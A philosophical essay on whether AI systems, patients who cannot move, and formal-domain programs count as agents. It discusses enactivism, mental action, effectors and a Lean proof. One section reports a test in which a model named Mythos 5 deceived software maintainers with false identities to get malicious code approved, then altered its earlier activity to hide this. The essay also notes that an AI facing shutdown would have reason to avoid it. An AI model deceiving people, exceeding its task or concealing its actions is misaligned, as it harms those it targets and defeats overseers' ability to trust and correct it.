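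Barandiaran and colleagues don't discuss thermostats, but a thermostat fairly clearly fails to meet all their conditions for agency. It arguably meets the asymmetry condition, because switching the heater on changes how the room's temperature develops. It lacks individuality, because its case and switch last equally well whether it works or not, and nothing it does makes or repairs them. It also lacks norms of its own, because the owner chose the settings of 19 °C and 21 °C, and lowering both by ten degrees would make the people in the room suffer without harming the thermostat. A thermostat whose circuits cracked in frost would benefit from its own heating, but it still would not make or repair its own parts.

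The robot arm fails in the same way, so having a body in the ordinary sense does not make something an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues consider life sufficient for agency but not necessary, because other processes, such as patterns of brain activity or habits that persist only through repetition, might also form networks that sustain themselves.

Barandiaran and colleagues exclude systems that merely optimise a function somebody else has fixed, which rules out most trained programs. This seems hasty, because people also get many of their norms from others. But the account accepts such norms if the individual has internalised them and is affected by its success or failure in meeting them. A trained model has arguably internalised its training, but on this account its failures still have no consequences for the model itself.

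### The verdict on language models

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions to ChatGPT and conclude that it does not meet them. They acknowledge that theories which equate thinking with processing representations would readily count it as an agent.

| Condition | Verdict | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Fails | People build and maintain it, and it is unclear whether the individual would be the text, the connection strengths or the hardware |
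| Asymmetry | Partly fails | It waits for a prompt and keeps no internal state, but each word it writes influences the next |
| Normativity | Fails | People chose its training target, it is never at risk, and it doesn't notice its mistakes unless prompted |

They compare the model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and pursues his plan using notes and photographs. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks".

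The objection that AI systems only partly meet the asymmetry condition, which requires an agent to be the source of its activity, hardly applies to the systems of 2026. During a long task, a computer-using model may choose hundreds of commands after a single instruction, and an employee who works from one instruction is still the source of the work. The model itself retains nothing between calls, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, so the candidate for agency has to be the whole system, including its stored notes. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) likewise denies agency to chatbots that retain nothing, but it judges systems with memory and tools by the role these play in behaviour, not just by whether the system has them.

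Models can now notice some of their own mistakes, so the claim that they never do is also out of date. Models trained to reason revise their work before answering, and coding agents run tests and repair what fails. But the systems in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which sent email, ran commands and managed files on their own, could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) separate whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the standards are its own. Current systems increasingly evaluate themselves, but by standards that come from training and instructions.

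Individuality is the condition that AI models still clearly fail. A starved bacterium falls apart, but a model that nobody runs for a year works exactly as before, and its saved notes do not decay. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) similarly concludes that personal assistants that run continuously take part in conversation but have neither a body nor precariousness, the risk of breaking down unless they act. It says that some existing artificial systems have both.

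Whether software is precarious may depend more on how companies run it than on the software itself. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* calls an artefact precarious if its ability to continue can deteriorate, if its own actions affect this, and if the changes shape its later behaviour. A program that would be switched off unless it earned enough to cover its server costs would seem to meet this definition. An enactivist could object that the server's owner sets the price, but animals also depend on conditions they do not control, such as how much grain a mouse can find in a field. Unlike the mouse, though, the program would not produce its own parts.

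Some writers on AI keep the names of the conditions for agency but make them easier to meet. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), for example, takes normativity to mean that specific goals guide behaviour, a condition that almost any chess program meets.

The theorem prover fails to qualify as an agent for the same reasons as the language models. Barandiaran and Almendros say that someone being looked after by a nurse in hospital is a patient rather than an agent in that exchange, even though the care serves the person's own norms. The paralysed person is therefore not an agent in relation to the room, but may be one in relation to their own thoughts if mental actions count.

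### History, repertoire and environment

A definition of agency can be strict without requiring agents to be alive. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), Van Lier objects that Floridi's broad definition makes an earthquake an agent, because an earthquake changes its surroundings. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil look for a threshold that humans and higher animals meet, and that a machine could also meet without being alive or conscious.

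They call something an agent if things can be "up to" it, as it can be up to a cat whether to push a glass off a table. Three factors shape what is up to an agent. Its accessible history is what it has learned and done as an individual. Its adaptive repertoire is the set of things it can do, which must be able to grow. Its environment offers opportunities and obstacles. The agent's actions change all three. An agent also develops new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, some octopuses have learned that they catch more prey when they hunt with certain fish, and they may then start to look for those fish.

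Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil test this account on two systems from 2023. Coscientist connected GPT-4 to web search, technical manuals, a program for running code and laboratory equipment, and carried out chemical reactions on request. Coscientist fails the test because its set of tools was fixed and it forgot everything after each experiment. The second system, Smallville, was a simulated town in which a language model controlled each character. The characters stored their experiences, retrieved the relevant ones, occasionally summarised them and planned their days. The researchers prompted one character to organise a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and those who accepted changed their plans. These characters pass the test inside the town, but the town's software fixed the effects of every possible action in advance.

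The obvious next step was to combine Smallville's memory with Coscientist's tools and let the system write its own tools. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil expected that such systems might exist by the time their article appeared. By 2026 a coding agent could keep notes from one project to the next, write its own programs and work on the open internet. If it learns that early testing saves time and begins new projects by writing tests, it has developed a goal much as the octopus did.

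Such an agent plausibly meets this threshold but not the enactive one. The bacterium meets the enactive threshold but fails this one, because van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think a single cell's reactions depend on what kind of organism it is, not on what it has learned as an individual. They describe what constrains an agent's choices but deliberately do not explain how anything comes to be up to the agent, which is what sceptics about language models most want to know.

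### Does intelligence itself need a body?

Brooks separately claimed that intelligence itself has to develop from sensing and moving. One of the robots from his laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Herbert, wandered through offices collecting empty drink cans. It had no central plan. One part found a can and parked the robot in front of it but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The parts coordinated through their effects on the world, which is what Brooks meant by calling the world its own best model.

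Brooks also argued from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, while writing is only about 5,000 years old. He inferred that moving and surviving are the hard part, and that reasoning and language are fairly simple once a creature can do both.

The robot Herbert shows that useful behaviour does not always need a central model of the world. But collecting cans is a narrow task, and Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that an agent able to pursue many long sequences of goals must encode such a model. The evolutionary argument explains how animals came to reason, but it does not rule out other routes, and language models have since settled open problems in mathematics without first learning to move.

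Another argument for the body concerns meaning. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. To solve this "symbol grounding problem", Harnad proposed tying some basic words to the ability to recognise things through the senses and building other words from them. For example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description.

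Researchers disagree about whether a system can learn meaning from text alone. Ma and Narayanan describe the common view, which Bender and Koller defended in 2020, that nobody can learn what words mean from their form without something outside the text. They also cite opposing evidence that language models form internal representations of where places are and when events happened. Matching the world is not enough to give a representation meaning, since a damp stain could match the outline of France by chance. The models' representations, however, match because they come from text by people who knew the places. Even if Harnad is right, his argument shows only that meaning requires sensors and perhaps action, not a living body.

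### Grounding without embodiment

Ma and Narayanan think that a digital environment can supply grounding. They base their case on four properties, which they chose by comparing five established definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's, and they treat a system that has all four as intelligent.

| Property | Does it need grounding? | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes | Symbols alone are neither good nor bad, so something outside them must rank situations |
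| Prediction | No | Language models predict text from statistical patterns |
| Understanding causality | Yes | A system must act and observe what changes |
| Learning from experience | Yes | Feedback must show which results are better |

None of these, they argue, needs a body.

If the four properties are enough for intelligence and a system without a body can have all of them, it follows that intelligence doesn't require a body. The claim that intelligence requires grounding needs the further premise that intelligence is impossible without at least one of the three grounded properties. Ma and Narayanan say that prediction alone satisfies none of their five definitions, but a defender of the informational view would reject those definitions.

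Ma and Narayanan's premise about motivation conflicts with the view of the enactivists, who tie motivation to survival. Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just a long and difficult goal, and that a hard enough digital goal would serve as well. But the enactivists' point is that the agent must have something to lose, however difficult its goal is. Ma and Narayanan can ignore this because they allow that an algorithm that cares about nothing and only follows instructions could be intelligent. Both sides may therefore be right, Ma and Narayanan about intelligence and the enactivists about agency.

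The premise also stretches the word "grounding". Chess positions can be ranked by how much they help a player win, but they don't represent anything outside the game. If the rules of chess count as an external reality, grounding needs only feedback that the system doesn't control, which is much less than Harnad required.

The premise that prediction works without grounding is probably true, but language models are a poor example of it. If human writing already grounds their words, as some researchers think, the models aren't predicting without grounding. A program that continues a repeating pattern of meaningless shapes is a better example.

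Like the barometer, Rafiee and Sutton's example of traffic lights supports the premise about causality. A system that has only watched the lights can predict that yellow follows green, but that pattern doesn't help it when the lights get stuck. Still, acting isn't the only way to learn about causes. Astronomers know that the Moon raises tides although nobody has moved it, and a reader can learn from a manual which button changes the light. When experiments are necessary, software can run them without a body, for instance by changing one line of a program and comparing the results.

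Ma and Narayanan cite programs that mastered chess and Go by trial and error, which are good evidence that learning from experience doesn't require a body. They also cite AlphaFold, but it learned to predict protein structures mostly from known examples rather than by trial and error. It is less clear that intelligence always requires learning from experience, since people who can't form lasting memories can still reason.

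Critics also object that digital environments contain too little information. Ma and Narayanan reply by citing the sampling theorem, under which a signal can be reconstructed from samples taken at more than twice its highest frequency. Sound up to 20,000 cycles per second, roughly the limit of human hearing, needs just over 40,000 samples per second. The theorem shows that a digital channel can carry a rich signal, but it doesn't show that anyone has built a digital world as rich as the physical one. Ma and Narayanan concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, and they expected artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies.

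### Does the strict definition miss the risk?

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Mythos 5, then unreleased, researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several false identities and tried to trick one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The enactive account implies that no agent did any of this, so a safety engineer could fairly object that, like definitions built for assigning blame, it leaves out what matters most.

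Enactivists can reply that risk and agency are different questions, since earthquakes are dangerous but aren't agents, and harmless bacteria can be agents. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves warn that dismissing language models as mere statistics hides dangers. They point out that small errors can accumulate when nobody is watching. If a system gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also want fail-safes for systems that only resemble agents.

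The reply is logically sound, but it works only if nobody takes "not an agent" to mean "safe". Barandiaran and Almendros come close to encouraging that reading when they suggest that the lack of agency may be a deliberate safety feature, because a system that creates its own norms could revolt. But Mythos 5 could deceive people without norms of its own, because a goal from outside and skill at finding ways to reach it were enough.

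Fourie proposes separating moral agency from legal agency. A company can own property and be sued without having a conscience, and an AI system's actions could likewise have legal consequences whether or not it is a moral agent. The enactive conditions would still be relevant to safety, because a program that had to earn its server costs would have a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever task its users gave it.

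## Whether acting requires physical effectors

Someone can reject the enactivists' demand for a self-sustaining body and still think that an agent needs something to act with. On this view, a mind with no hands, motors or network connection may think as well as anyone, but it never does anything. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent is something that can act.
2. To act is to bring about, under one's own control, a change outside one's own thinking.
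3. That change must be physical.
4. A system without effectors cannot bring about such a change.

So a system without effectors is not an agent. The argument is valid if its words keep the same meaning throughout, and "can" is the most likely to shift. A pianist whose piano is in storage can play in the sense that she knows how, but not in the sense that she has a piano available. The argument makes effectors necessary but not sufficient for agency, so its defenders don't have to count the robot arm as an agent.

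### Acting with the mind alone

Mental actions are the obvious counterexample to the premise that acting means changing something outside one's own thinking. The philosopher Antonia Peacocke, in *Mental Action*, gives examples such as adding 67 and 78, recalling a birthday party and deciding to go to the park. She contrasts these with things that merely happen in a mind, such as a tune that keeps repeating. Not all mental activity is mental action. The visual system, for example, joins an object's separate features into one image, but the person looking doesn't control this process and may not know about it.

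On Peacocke's account, a person who acts intentionally has an idea of doing a certain thing. This idea guides what happens, and the person uses it to judge whether the result is a success. Suppose you need an adjective to fill a gap in a word game. You reject the first few words that come to mind because they are nouns, and then you think of "squishy". Although you didn't pick that word in advance, you intentionally thought of an adjective, because you corrected yourself along the way. Someone tracing a picture also corrects themselves when the pen slips and they steer it back to the line.

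Guidance matters because an intention can cause an event without controlling it. Peacocke repeats Donald Davidson's example of a climber who intends to drop his partner. The intention makes him so nervous that the rope slips out of his hands. His intention causes the fall, but he doesn't drop his partner intentionally.

According to Peacocke, philosophers no longer dispute that mental action exists, only how much of it there is. Some used to treat it as a weaker version of outward action. In 1959, Stuart Hampshire compared silently agreeing with a claim to holding back a spoken "yes". That comparison doesn't fit someone who adds numbers in their head to pass the time, because they aren't holding anything back.

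Galen Strawson (2003), in *Mental ballistics*, thinks there is very little mental action. We can set our minds to a topic and drag our attention back when it wanders, but after that we wait for thoughts to arrive. He compares the arrival of a thought to a dart entering the board, which isn't a further action by the player who threw it. *What Is ‘Mental Action’?* traces his main argument to a puzzle about intentions. You can't intend to judge that 48 and 67 make 115, because anyone with that intention already has the answer.

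This puzzle sets too high a standard for control. Seli (2017), in *Strawson’s Case for Mental Passivity*, gives the example of dividing 1,216 by 8. You start with 12 divided by 8, get 1 with 4 left over, and carry on until you reach 152. If control required knowing the exact result beforehand, nobody would need to calculate. Strawson also objects that we produce thoughts only indirectly, by starting a process that then runs by itself. Seli replies that we can control something indirectly, as we do when we raise an arm, which also relies on nerves and muscles that run by themselves.

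Wu, in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, takes this reply further. When you reach for a glass, you don't choose the exact path of your hand or the force of your grip. If having automatic parts kept something from being an action, no bodily movement would count as one. Wu proposes that one event can be automatic in some respects and controlled in others. A pianist who has mastered a piece controls which piece she plays, but her fingering is automatic. Similarly, "8 and 7 make 15" may come to mind automatically, but you control the addition, because your intention to add is the reason you recalled that fact rather than another.

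Strawson also reports that thinking feels to him like waiting. Seli suspects that Strawson's theory may have shaped this feeling, and cites an experiment in which people who had read essays against free will showed a weaker implicit sense of controlling their own movements.

*What Is 'Mental Action'?* gives perhaps the simplest reply by comparing mental arithmetic with arithmetic on paper. In both cases, the digits spring to mind in the same way and the person decides whether to carry on or stop. If the written calculation is an action, then so is the silent one. The comparison also suggests that the moving hand contributes little to making the written calculation an action.

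Even Strawson counts setting one's mind to a topic as an action, and it requires no effector, so his view doesn't support the effector argument. The premise also depends on the assumption that every action brings about a separate result, which may be false. Boyle (2010), in a review of the essay collection *Mental Actions*, describes Brian O'Shaughnessy's view that when we talk silently to ourselves, the willing is the whole of the action and produces nothing further.

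### Can a purely inner act fail?

A better defence of the premise accepts that mental actions exist but denies that they are enough to make an agent. *An Eye for an 'I'* (Miller, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, defines agency as the capacity to act with an expectation of the outcome and to compare that expectation with what happens. A basketball player, for example, expects a shot to go in, sees it bounce off the rim and adjusts the next one. Animals do something similar at a basic level. The brain sends a copy of each movement command to its sensory systems, which lets the animal predict what it will feel and notice anything unexpected.

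Miller argues that a purely inner act produces no independent result that could contradict the agent's expectation. For example, working out what a sum would come to is already doing the sum, so the expectation and the act are the same thing. In her words, the feedback loop "collapses in on itself". She concludes that a full agent must be able to act on an external world.

Suppose the paralysed person adds 48 and 67 but forgets to carry the 1, and gets 105. They had expected a little under 120, because 50 and 70 make 120. Since 105 looks too low, they try another way, adding 50 and 67 to get 117 and then subtracting 2 to get 115. They then go back and find the missing 1. The result differed from what the person expected, and they noticed and corrected the mistake without outside help. Miller's argument fails for sums because an estimate is not the calculation, and because the right answer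 doesn't depend on what anyone expects.

The argument works better for daydreams. If you imagine throwing a ball and it going in, nothing can make it miss. But imagination can go wrong when there is a standard to meet. In Peacocke's example, you recite the American Pledge of Allegiance in your head, and you can get a word wrong and go back.

Miller could answer that a mind checking itself may repeat its own mistakes, but whether it does depends on how it checks. Someone who slips on one sum in twenty, and checks with a second method that fails equally often but independently, will be wrong both times in only one sum in 400. Someone who believes that 8 and 7 make 14 will get 114 every time they add 67 and 48 digit by digit, but rounding 48 up to 50 and then subtracting 2 gives 115, which shows that something is wrong. The check would miss only an error that affects both methods in the same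 way.

To catch such an error, the person needs information from outside, but they don't need an effector to get it. They could hear a nurse read out the total of a bill for 48 and 67 dollars. So even if agency requires independent feedback, it doesn't follow that it requires the power to change the world. (A proof checker gives a program feedback of a much stricter kind.)

Miller herself accepts that a blindfolded player who throws the ball into the basket has done so intentionally, even if the player never learns that it went in. Feedback therefore can't be a condition on each separate action. It is more plausibly a condition on acquiring the capacity to act, since a creature that had never sensed anything would have no basis for expecting one result rather than another. But the paralysed person has had years of feedback. Miller finds the case of someone who suddenly loses all sensation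 harder, but concludes that this person is no longer an agent because they have lost control over themselves and the world. This overlooks the control they still have over what they think about.

### Actions in a world that isn't physical

The premise that the change must be physical faces a different counterexample. A hypothetical brain in a vat of nutrients is connected to a computer that reads the commands it sends to its missing muscles and returns the signals that eyes, ears and skin would have sent. When the brain decides to throw a ball, the computer calculates the flight, and the brain sees the ball miss. There is no arm and no ball, but the brain can learn from the miss and throw better next time.

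Miller denies that this brain is embodied, because it doesn't control any physical objects. But she grants that it may well be an agent, since its mental states could be identical to those of a twin who throws a real ball. It matters to her that something other than the brain generates the simulated world. The computer can surprise the brain in the vat, whereas a dreamer's own brain produces everything in the dream. She gives up the premise by accepting that an external world needn't be physical.

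The computer is physical and its memory changes whenever the brain throws, so a defender of the premise can say that the brain makes a physical change. But in this sense a text-only model also makes a physical change with every word it produces, and so does someone doing mental arithmetic, if thoughts are events in the brain. The premise therefore either excludes the brain in the vat, which seems wrong, or excludes almost nothing.

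Miller still requires an agent to have a "sense of embodiment", which she describes at one point as the belief that it is an embodied creature. Her argument doesn't support a condition that strong. If the brain found out it was in a vat, it could still aim simulated balls at simulated baskets and learn from its misses. It needs a world that responds independently, and it can have one without believing that it has a body.

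She applies the same idea to language models. She thinks they do interact with an external world, which consists of users' text and the models' own outputs, but that this world's narrowness limits what they can do. If she is right, the models lack a varied environment, and physical objects are only one way to provide that variety.

### Is text an effector?

Suppose a homeowner stops a flood in the house by closing the valve that a text-only model identified. The model could not have turned the valve itself, but its words changed what happened in the house. If an effector is any part through which a system changes its environment, the model's text output channel seems to qualify.

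Measures of influence such as empowerment don't distinguish between a person who reads a model's output and a circuit that responds to it. Empowerment is the same whether a homeowner follows the model's choice between two valves nine times in ten or a circuit lights the correct one of two lamps nine times in ten. But unlike a circuit, a homeowner can consider the advice and refuse. Some people conclude that the reader's decision breaks the connection between the model's output and the result, so that only the reader acted.

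In *Agency and Embodiment*, Himmelreich (2018) argues against the view that outward action always requires the agent's own biological body to move. In his example, Twin Jim breaks a shed window by throwing a stone, while Jim breaks one by using his brain signals to fire a ball-shooting machine as his body stays still. The cases differ only in the tool, so if Twin Jim's breaking the window is an action, Jim's is too. Every action has an agent, and the machine can't be the agent because it has no mental states, so the agent must be Jim. Himmelreich also distinguishes three kinds of action without ordinary embodiment.

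| Kind | Agent | Who performs the action | What moves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy action | The president | A spokesperson | The spokesperson's body | Delivering the president's statement |
| Extended action | Jim | Jim | A machine | Breaking a window by brain signals |
| Extended movement | A paraplegic man | The same man | An artificial body that counts as his | Walking in a remote-controlled body |

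The model didn't close the valve in any of these senses. The closest is proxy action, which Himmelreich illustrates with a mafia boss who forces a subordinate to steal a ring and is therefore an agent of the theft. But nobody forced the homeowner, who had a good reason to close the valve. It is more natural to say that the homeowner closed the valve and the model, if it is an agent at all, gave advice. Giving advice is also an action, as when a human plumber explains over the telephone which valve to close.

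A reader who exercises less judgment over a model's output has a smaller share in the resulting action. An office clerk who pastes every command the model writes into a computer, without reading it, works much like a network connection. With no change to its software, the text-only model then has nearly the same reach as a model that operates a computer directly.

Deception also shifts the credit for an action. Suppose the model says that a valve shuts off the water when it actually releases gas, and the homeowner turns it. Peacocke and Miller both discuss Davidson's example of a man who intentionally turns on a light and, without knowing or intending it, alerts a prowler. Likewise, the homeowner intentionally turns the valve but does not intentionally release the gas. If anyone releases the gas intentionally, it is whoever wrote or planned the message. The deceived reader looks more like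 the model's effector than a well-informed reader does.

Often, however, the AI system is the proxy. When a company's chatbot tells a customer that a refund is on its way, the chatbot is in the spokesperson's position and the company is in the president's. The chatbot performs the action, but that doesn't make it the agent.

Himmelreich also requires every agent to have mental states, such as beliefs, desires or intentions. He argues that groups don't need bodies to be agents, but he leaves open whether they have minds. A sceptic about language models can therefore accept everything he says about bodies and still deny that a model acts when it gives advice, on the grounds that it has no mind.

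### People who cannot move

Doctors have found patients in a position close to that of the paralysed person in the test case. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes the best-known early example, which Adrian Owen and colleagues published in 2006. After a severe brain injury, a 23-year-old woman had spent five months in a vegetative state, awake but showing no sign of awareness. While a scanner measured blood flow in her brain, the researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each instruction increased blood flow in particular regions, and the patterns resembled those of healthy volunteers.

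*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined data from six centres on 353 adults with disorders of consciousness to find out how common such responses are. Trained staff tested each person's behaviour with a standard scale. Other tests recorded blood flow or electrical activity in the brain while the person heard instructions such as "imagine opening and closing your hand". Of the 241 people who didn't follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed them in their brain activity.

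About half of those 60 had shown other signs of awareness at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes, so doctors hadn't thought all of them were unconscious. The patients were not a random sample, and the share with hidden responses ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. The true figure could still be higher than 25%. Of the 112 people who followed commands or spoke intelligibly at the bedside, only 43 (38%) passed the brain test, so a negative result is weak evidence that a patient can't respond.

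The tasks required patients to keep up the response over several minutes, which suggests that the word "tennis" did not just trigger the brain activity automatically. The analysis was also deliberately strict to avoid false positives. Holding a scene in mind on request for that long fits Peacocke's account of mental action well, because the person must notice when their attention drifts and bring it back.

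The scanner gives these patients a kind of output, since their thoughts now change what appears on a doctor's screen. If this output made them agents, as a defender of the effector argument might say, then the woman in Owen's study would have become an agent when the scan started and stopped being one when it ended, even though the scan changed only what other people could detect.

An implant can provide a more lasting output. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. He had lost all reliable control of his muscles, including those that move the eyes. Surgeons placed two arrays of 64 tiny electrodes each in the parts of his brain that plan and control movement.

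For almost three months the patient could not communicate through the implant. The researchers asked him to attempt or imagine moving his hand, tongue and feet, but found no consistent signal. On day 86 they began playing him a tone that rose and fell with the firing rate of selected nerve cells. He could change the tone on his first attempt, matched a target tone on day 98, and was spelling freely by day 106. A synthetic voice read out groups of letters and then single letters, and he raised the tone for yes and lowered it for no. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* reports that he had to make every selection twice, once to choose and once to confirm.

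He tried to spell on 107 days and produced intelligible text on 44 of them, at about one character a minute. He asked for his head to be kept straight, for goulash soup through his feeding tube, and for a beer. He told his young son that he loved him, and he suggested improvements to the software. This is only one patient, and the researchers had to recalibrate the system by hand during the day. Implants work far better for people who can still move a little. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reports on a man with severe weakness and slurred speech whose implant turned his attempts to speak into text with 97.5% accuracy.

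Earlier attempts to communicate with completely locked-in patients had failed, and one proposed explanation was that intentions die out when a person's efforts no longer have any effect. This resembles Miller's claim that agency depends on comparing expectations with results. The man's messages show that intentions don't die out in everyone, because he still had detailed wishes and plans. But feedback did matter for learning to use the implant, since he couldn't control it until he could hear the effect of his efforts.

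The man's case is also evidence against any rule that text can't be an effector. He could produce only letters, and his head moved only because somebody read them and moved it. A text-only model is in the same position in this respect. Hardly anyone would deny that the man acted when he asked for soup, so anyone who denies that the model acts has to point to some other difference between them.

### Having a capacity and having the means to use it

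The effector argument changes the meaning of "can" between its premises. The premise that an agent can act is plausible only if it refers to a capacity, because sleeping people are still agents although they aren't in a position to do much. The premise about effectors shows only that a system lacks the means to use such a capacity. A muscle relaxant can take away those means for an hour from a patient who is awake during surgery. If having the means were part of being an agent, the patient would stop being one when the drug took effect and start again when it wore off.

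The distinction also applies to the text-only model. It is the same language model as the computer-using one, so it has whatever capacity for action that model has and lacks only the means.

But if any possible change to a system counts as supplying the means, capacities become too easy to ascribe. A lump of iron doesn't have the capacity to weld just because someone could make it into a robot. Whether a system already has a capacity depends on how much of the change happens in the system itself and how much around it. The man with the implant had to learn a new skill, which took about three weeks of practice with the tone, but he already had wishes and could form sentences. By contrast, a language model that had never learned to interpret screenshots might click at random until someone trained it, and that training would give it part of the capacity itself.

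### The Weather Watchers

In his 1994 book *Mental Reality*, Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the surface of their planet. They have sensations, thoughts and desires, and they take a deep interest in the local weather. But they lack the physiology to behave in any way, and they have no disposition to behave either. They never send the kind of commands that an implant could pick up from a paralysed person's brain.

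Strawson used the example against philosophers who define the mind by its links to behaviour. They can reply that a Watcher who would do nothing to get rain, even if it could, doesn't really want it. This reply isn't decisive, because people can want it to have rained yesterday, which nobody can do anything about. Still, a creature whose desires never affected anything, including what it chose to think about, would be hard to distinguish from one that merely found rain pleasant.

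Whether the Watchers are agents depends on what happens in their thinking. Suppose one of them decides to forecast tomorrow's weather. It recalls past storms, notices that it has confused two of them, corrects itself and concludes that rain is coming. The next day is dry, so it revises its method. This Watcher counts as acting under Peacocke's account, and even under Strawson's, because it set its mind to a question. Miller would say it isn't a full agent because it can't manipulate anything, although the weather provides the independent check that she thought inner acts lacked. Another Watcher might have equally good forecasts occur to it without ever directing its thoughts. It could be as intelligent as the first on the informational view, but it would not be an agent.

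A language model can reason at length even if the surrounding software deletes all the text before anyone can read it. Before the deletion, each step affects the next, and the model may abandon one approach and try another. It is hard to say whether anything in the model guides this process the way an intention guides a person's thinking, but deleting the text afterward doesn't change the answer.

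## Agency in mathematics, games and software

Anyone who thinks a system can act without a body needs a way to tell real action in an abstract world from a figure of speech. Chess and mathematics are obvious candidates for such a world. A theorem prover might count as acting in one because it goes from one position to another, gets replies and sometimes reaches its target. But people describe almost any process as movement through an abstract world, as when they say that an economy is heading for recession, and most of these descriptions don't imply that anything is acting.

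### Navigating any space

Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, take nearly all such descriptions literally. They define a space as a collection of states with a measure of the distance between them, such as physical space, the set of all shapes a body could grow into, or the set of all patterns of gene activity in a cell. They propose that intelligence is competence in navigating any such space. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, adds that a competent navigator reaches desirable regions without getting stuck in local minima, where every small step makes things worse even though something better lies further away.

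Their most striking example is the planarian, a flatworm. When experimenters put planarians in a barium solution, which disrupts the electrical balance of nerve cells, the worms' heads quickly degenerate. The tails stay in the barium and grow new heads that it doesn't harm. The new heads differ from ordinary ones in the activity of only a handful of genes. Planarians don't meet barium in the wild, so they are unlikely to have evolved a specific response, and their cells don't reproduce fast enough for random variation and selection to produce one. Nor could the cells try every pattern of gene activity. Even if only 100 genes mattered and each could be only on or off, there would be about 10³⁰ patterns, many of them fatal.

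Nobody knows how the worms adapt to barium. Fields and Levin suggest that the cells may respond to it as they would to a familiar problem that they can already solve, such as overexcited nerves.

The proposal follows a remark by the psychologist William James, which Fields and Levin quote, that intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it. For example, when experimenters scrambled tadpoles' faces, the eyes and jaws moved along unusual paths, sometimes overshooting and coming back, and the animals still became largely normal frogs. If each organ had moved a set distance in a set direction, as the robot arm does, the frogs' faces would have been scrambled too.

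"Space" now covers too much. Fields and Levin write that one can regard any physical system as behaving in a space of this kind. A stone rolling downhill moves through the space of its possible positions, and it reaches low ground from many starting points. Levin's condition about local minima rules out the stone, which stops in the first hollow, but not a slowly cooling piece of metal, whose atoms jiggle out of poor arrangements and settle into better ones.

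Levin can accept the metal as a very minor case, because he places all systems on a continuum and asks which description gives the most prediction and control for the least effort. He warns that attributing hopes and dreams to a thermostat improves neither. His rule is sensible for a biologist looking for intelligence in unfamiliar places, but it doesn't establish when a space is more than an observer's way of arranging data. Someone who chooses the space after seeing the numbers can turn any random list into a direct route to its last number. Formal domains are a better place to look for real action, because their rules fix the positions and permitted moves before the system starts.

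### A short proof in Lean

A proof that 0 + n = n for every whole number n from 0 upwards is small enough to follow completely. The proof checker Lean defines addition by two rules:

n + 0 = n

n + (k + 1) = (n + k) + 1

Both rules work on the second number. To show that n + 0 = n, a system only has to cite the first rule. The mirror image, 0 + n = n, looks just as obvious, but neither rule applies to it, because Lean has no way to tell whether an unspecified n is 0 or one more than some other number. A system that tries the easy method first might proceed like this:

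| Move | Lean's reply | What remains to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Assert that both sides are the same by definition | Rejected | 0 + n = n |
| Use induction on n | Accepted | 0 + 0 = 0, and also 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1 on the assumption that 0 + k = k |
| Assert that 0 + 0 and 0 are the same by definition | Accepted | 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1, on the same assumption |
| Rewrite 0 + (k + 1) as (0 + k) + 1, then replace 0 + k with k | Accepted | Nothing |

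Induction in this sense is a method of strict proof, unlike the induction that infers the future from the past. If a statement holds for 0, and holds for k + 1 whenever it holds for a natural number k, then it holds for every natural number, just as a row of dominoes falls if the first one falls and each knocks over the next.

Lean's rejection of the first move shows only that this step doesn't prove the statement, not that the statement is false. The same move succeeds two lines later, where n is 0 and the first rule applies. Induction also shows why avoiding local minima matters in mathematics. Induction turns one open goal into two, so a system that always tried to reduce the number of open goals would never choose it and would never finish the proof.

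People chose the definition of addition and could have chosen a different one. If its rules worked on the first number instead of the second, 0 + n = n would follow in one step and n + 0 = n would need induction. But once the definition is set, the system cannot get Lean to accept the one-step proof of 0 + n = n.

### Four tests for action in a conceptual domain

The example suggests four tests of whether a system really acts in a domain.

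1. The domain can refuse a move.
2. The result isn't up to the system.
3. The change persists, so that later moves depend on it.
4. The system adjusts to what happens.

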